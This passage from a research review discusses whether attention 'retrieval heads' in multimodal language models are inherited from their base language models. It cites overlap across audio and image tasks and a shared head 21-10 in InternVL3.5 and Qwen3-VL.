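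Wang and colleagues obtained similar results with sound. In eight models that process text, images, video and audio, 69% to 83% of the top heads were the same whether the six-digit number was spoken or shown on screen. The top heads for natural images differed more, so what the model has to find seems to matter more than whether it is presented as sound or image. The heads' text-retrieval scores also correlated strongly with those in the language models that these systems were built from. The heads that retrieve spoken numbers therefore probably already retrieved text in the original language models, but Wang and colleagues don't report that overlap directly.

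The best evidence that image retrieval heads are inherited comes from models that share a language model but learned to process images separately. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports masking tests in which heads found in one such model were also critical in another, despite differences in the image-processing components and training. If training on images had formed these heads, they would probably be in different places in each model.

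*Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports that head 21-10 was the best at pointing to the right image in the 4B and 8B versions of both InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. On one test, it picked the right image 87% to 92% of the time, about as often as the full models answered correctly. Both model families build on Qwen3 language models, which can explain the match between models of the same size. This doesn't explain the match between the 4B and 8B versions, because separately trained models shouldn't have matching head indices. Each model has 1,152 heads, so a coincidence is unlikely. The two sizes may share some of their initial weights or training, but this is a guess.

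All these comparisons concern models that learned to handle images or sound, not models whose context was extended. To find out whether retrieval heads persist for image tasks, researchers would need to run the same masking test on those tasks as for text, before and after context extension.
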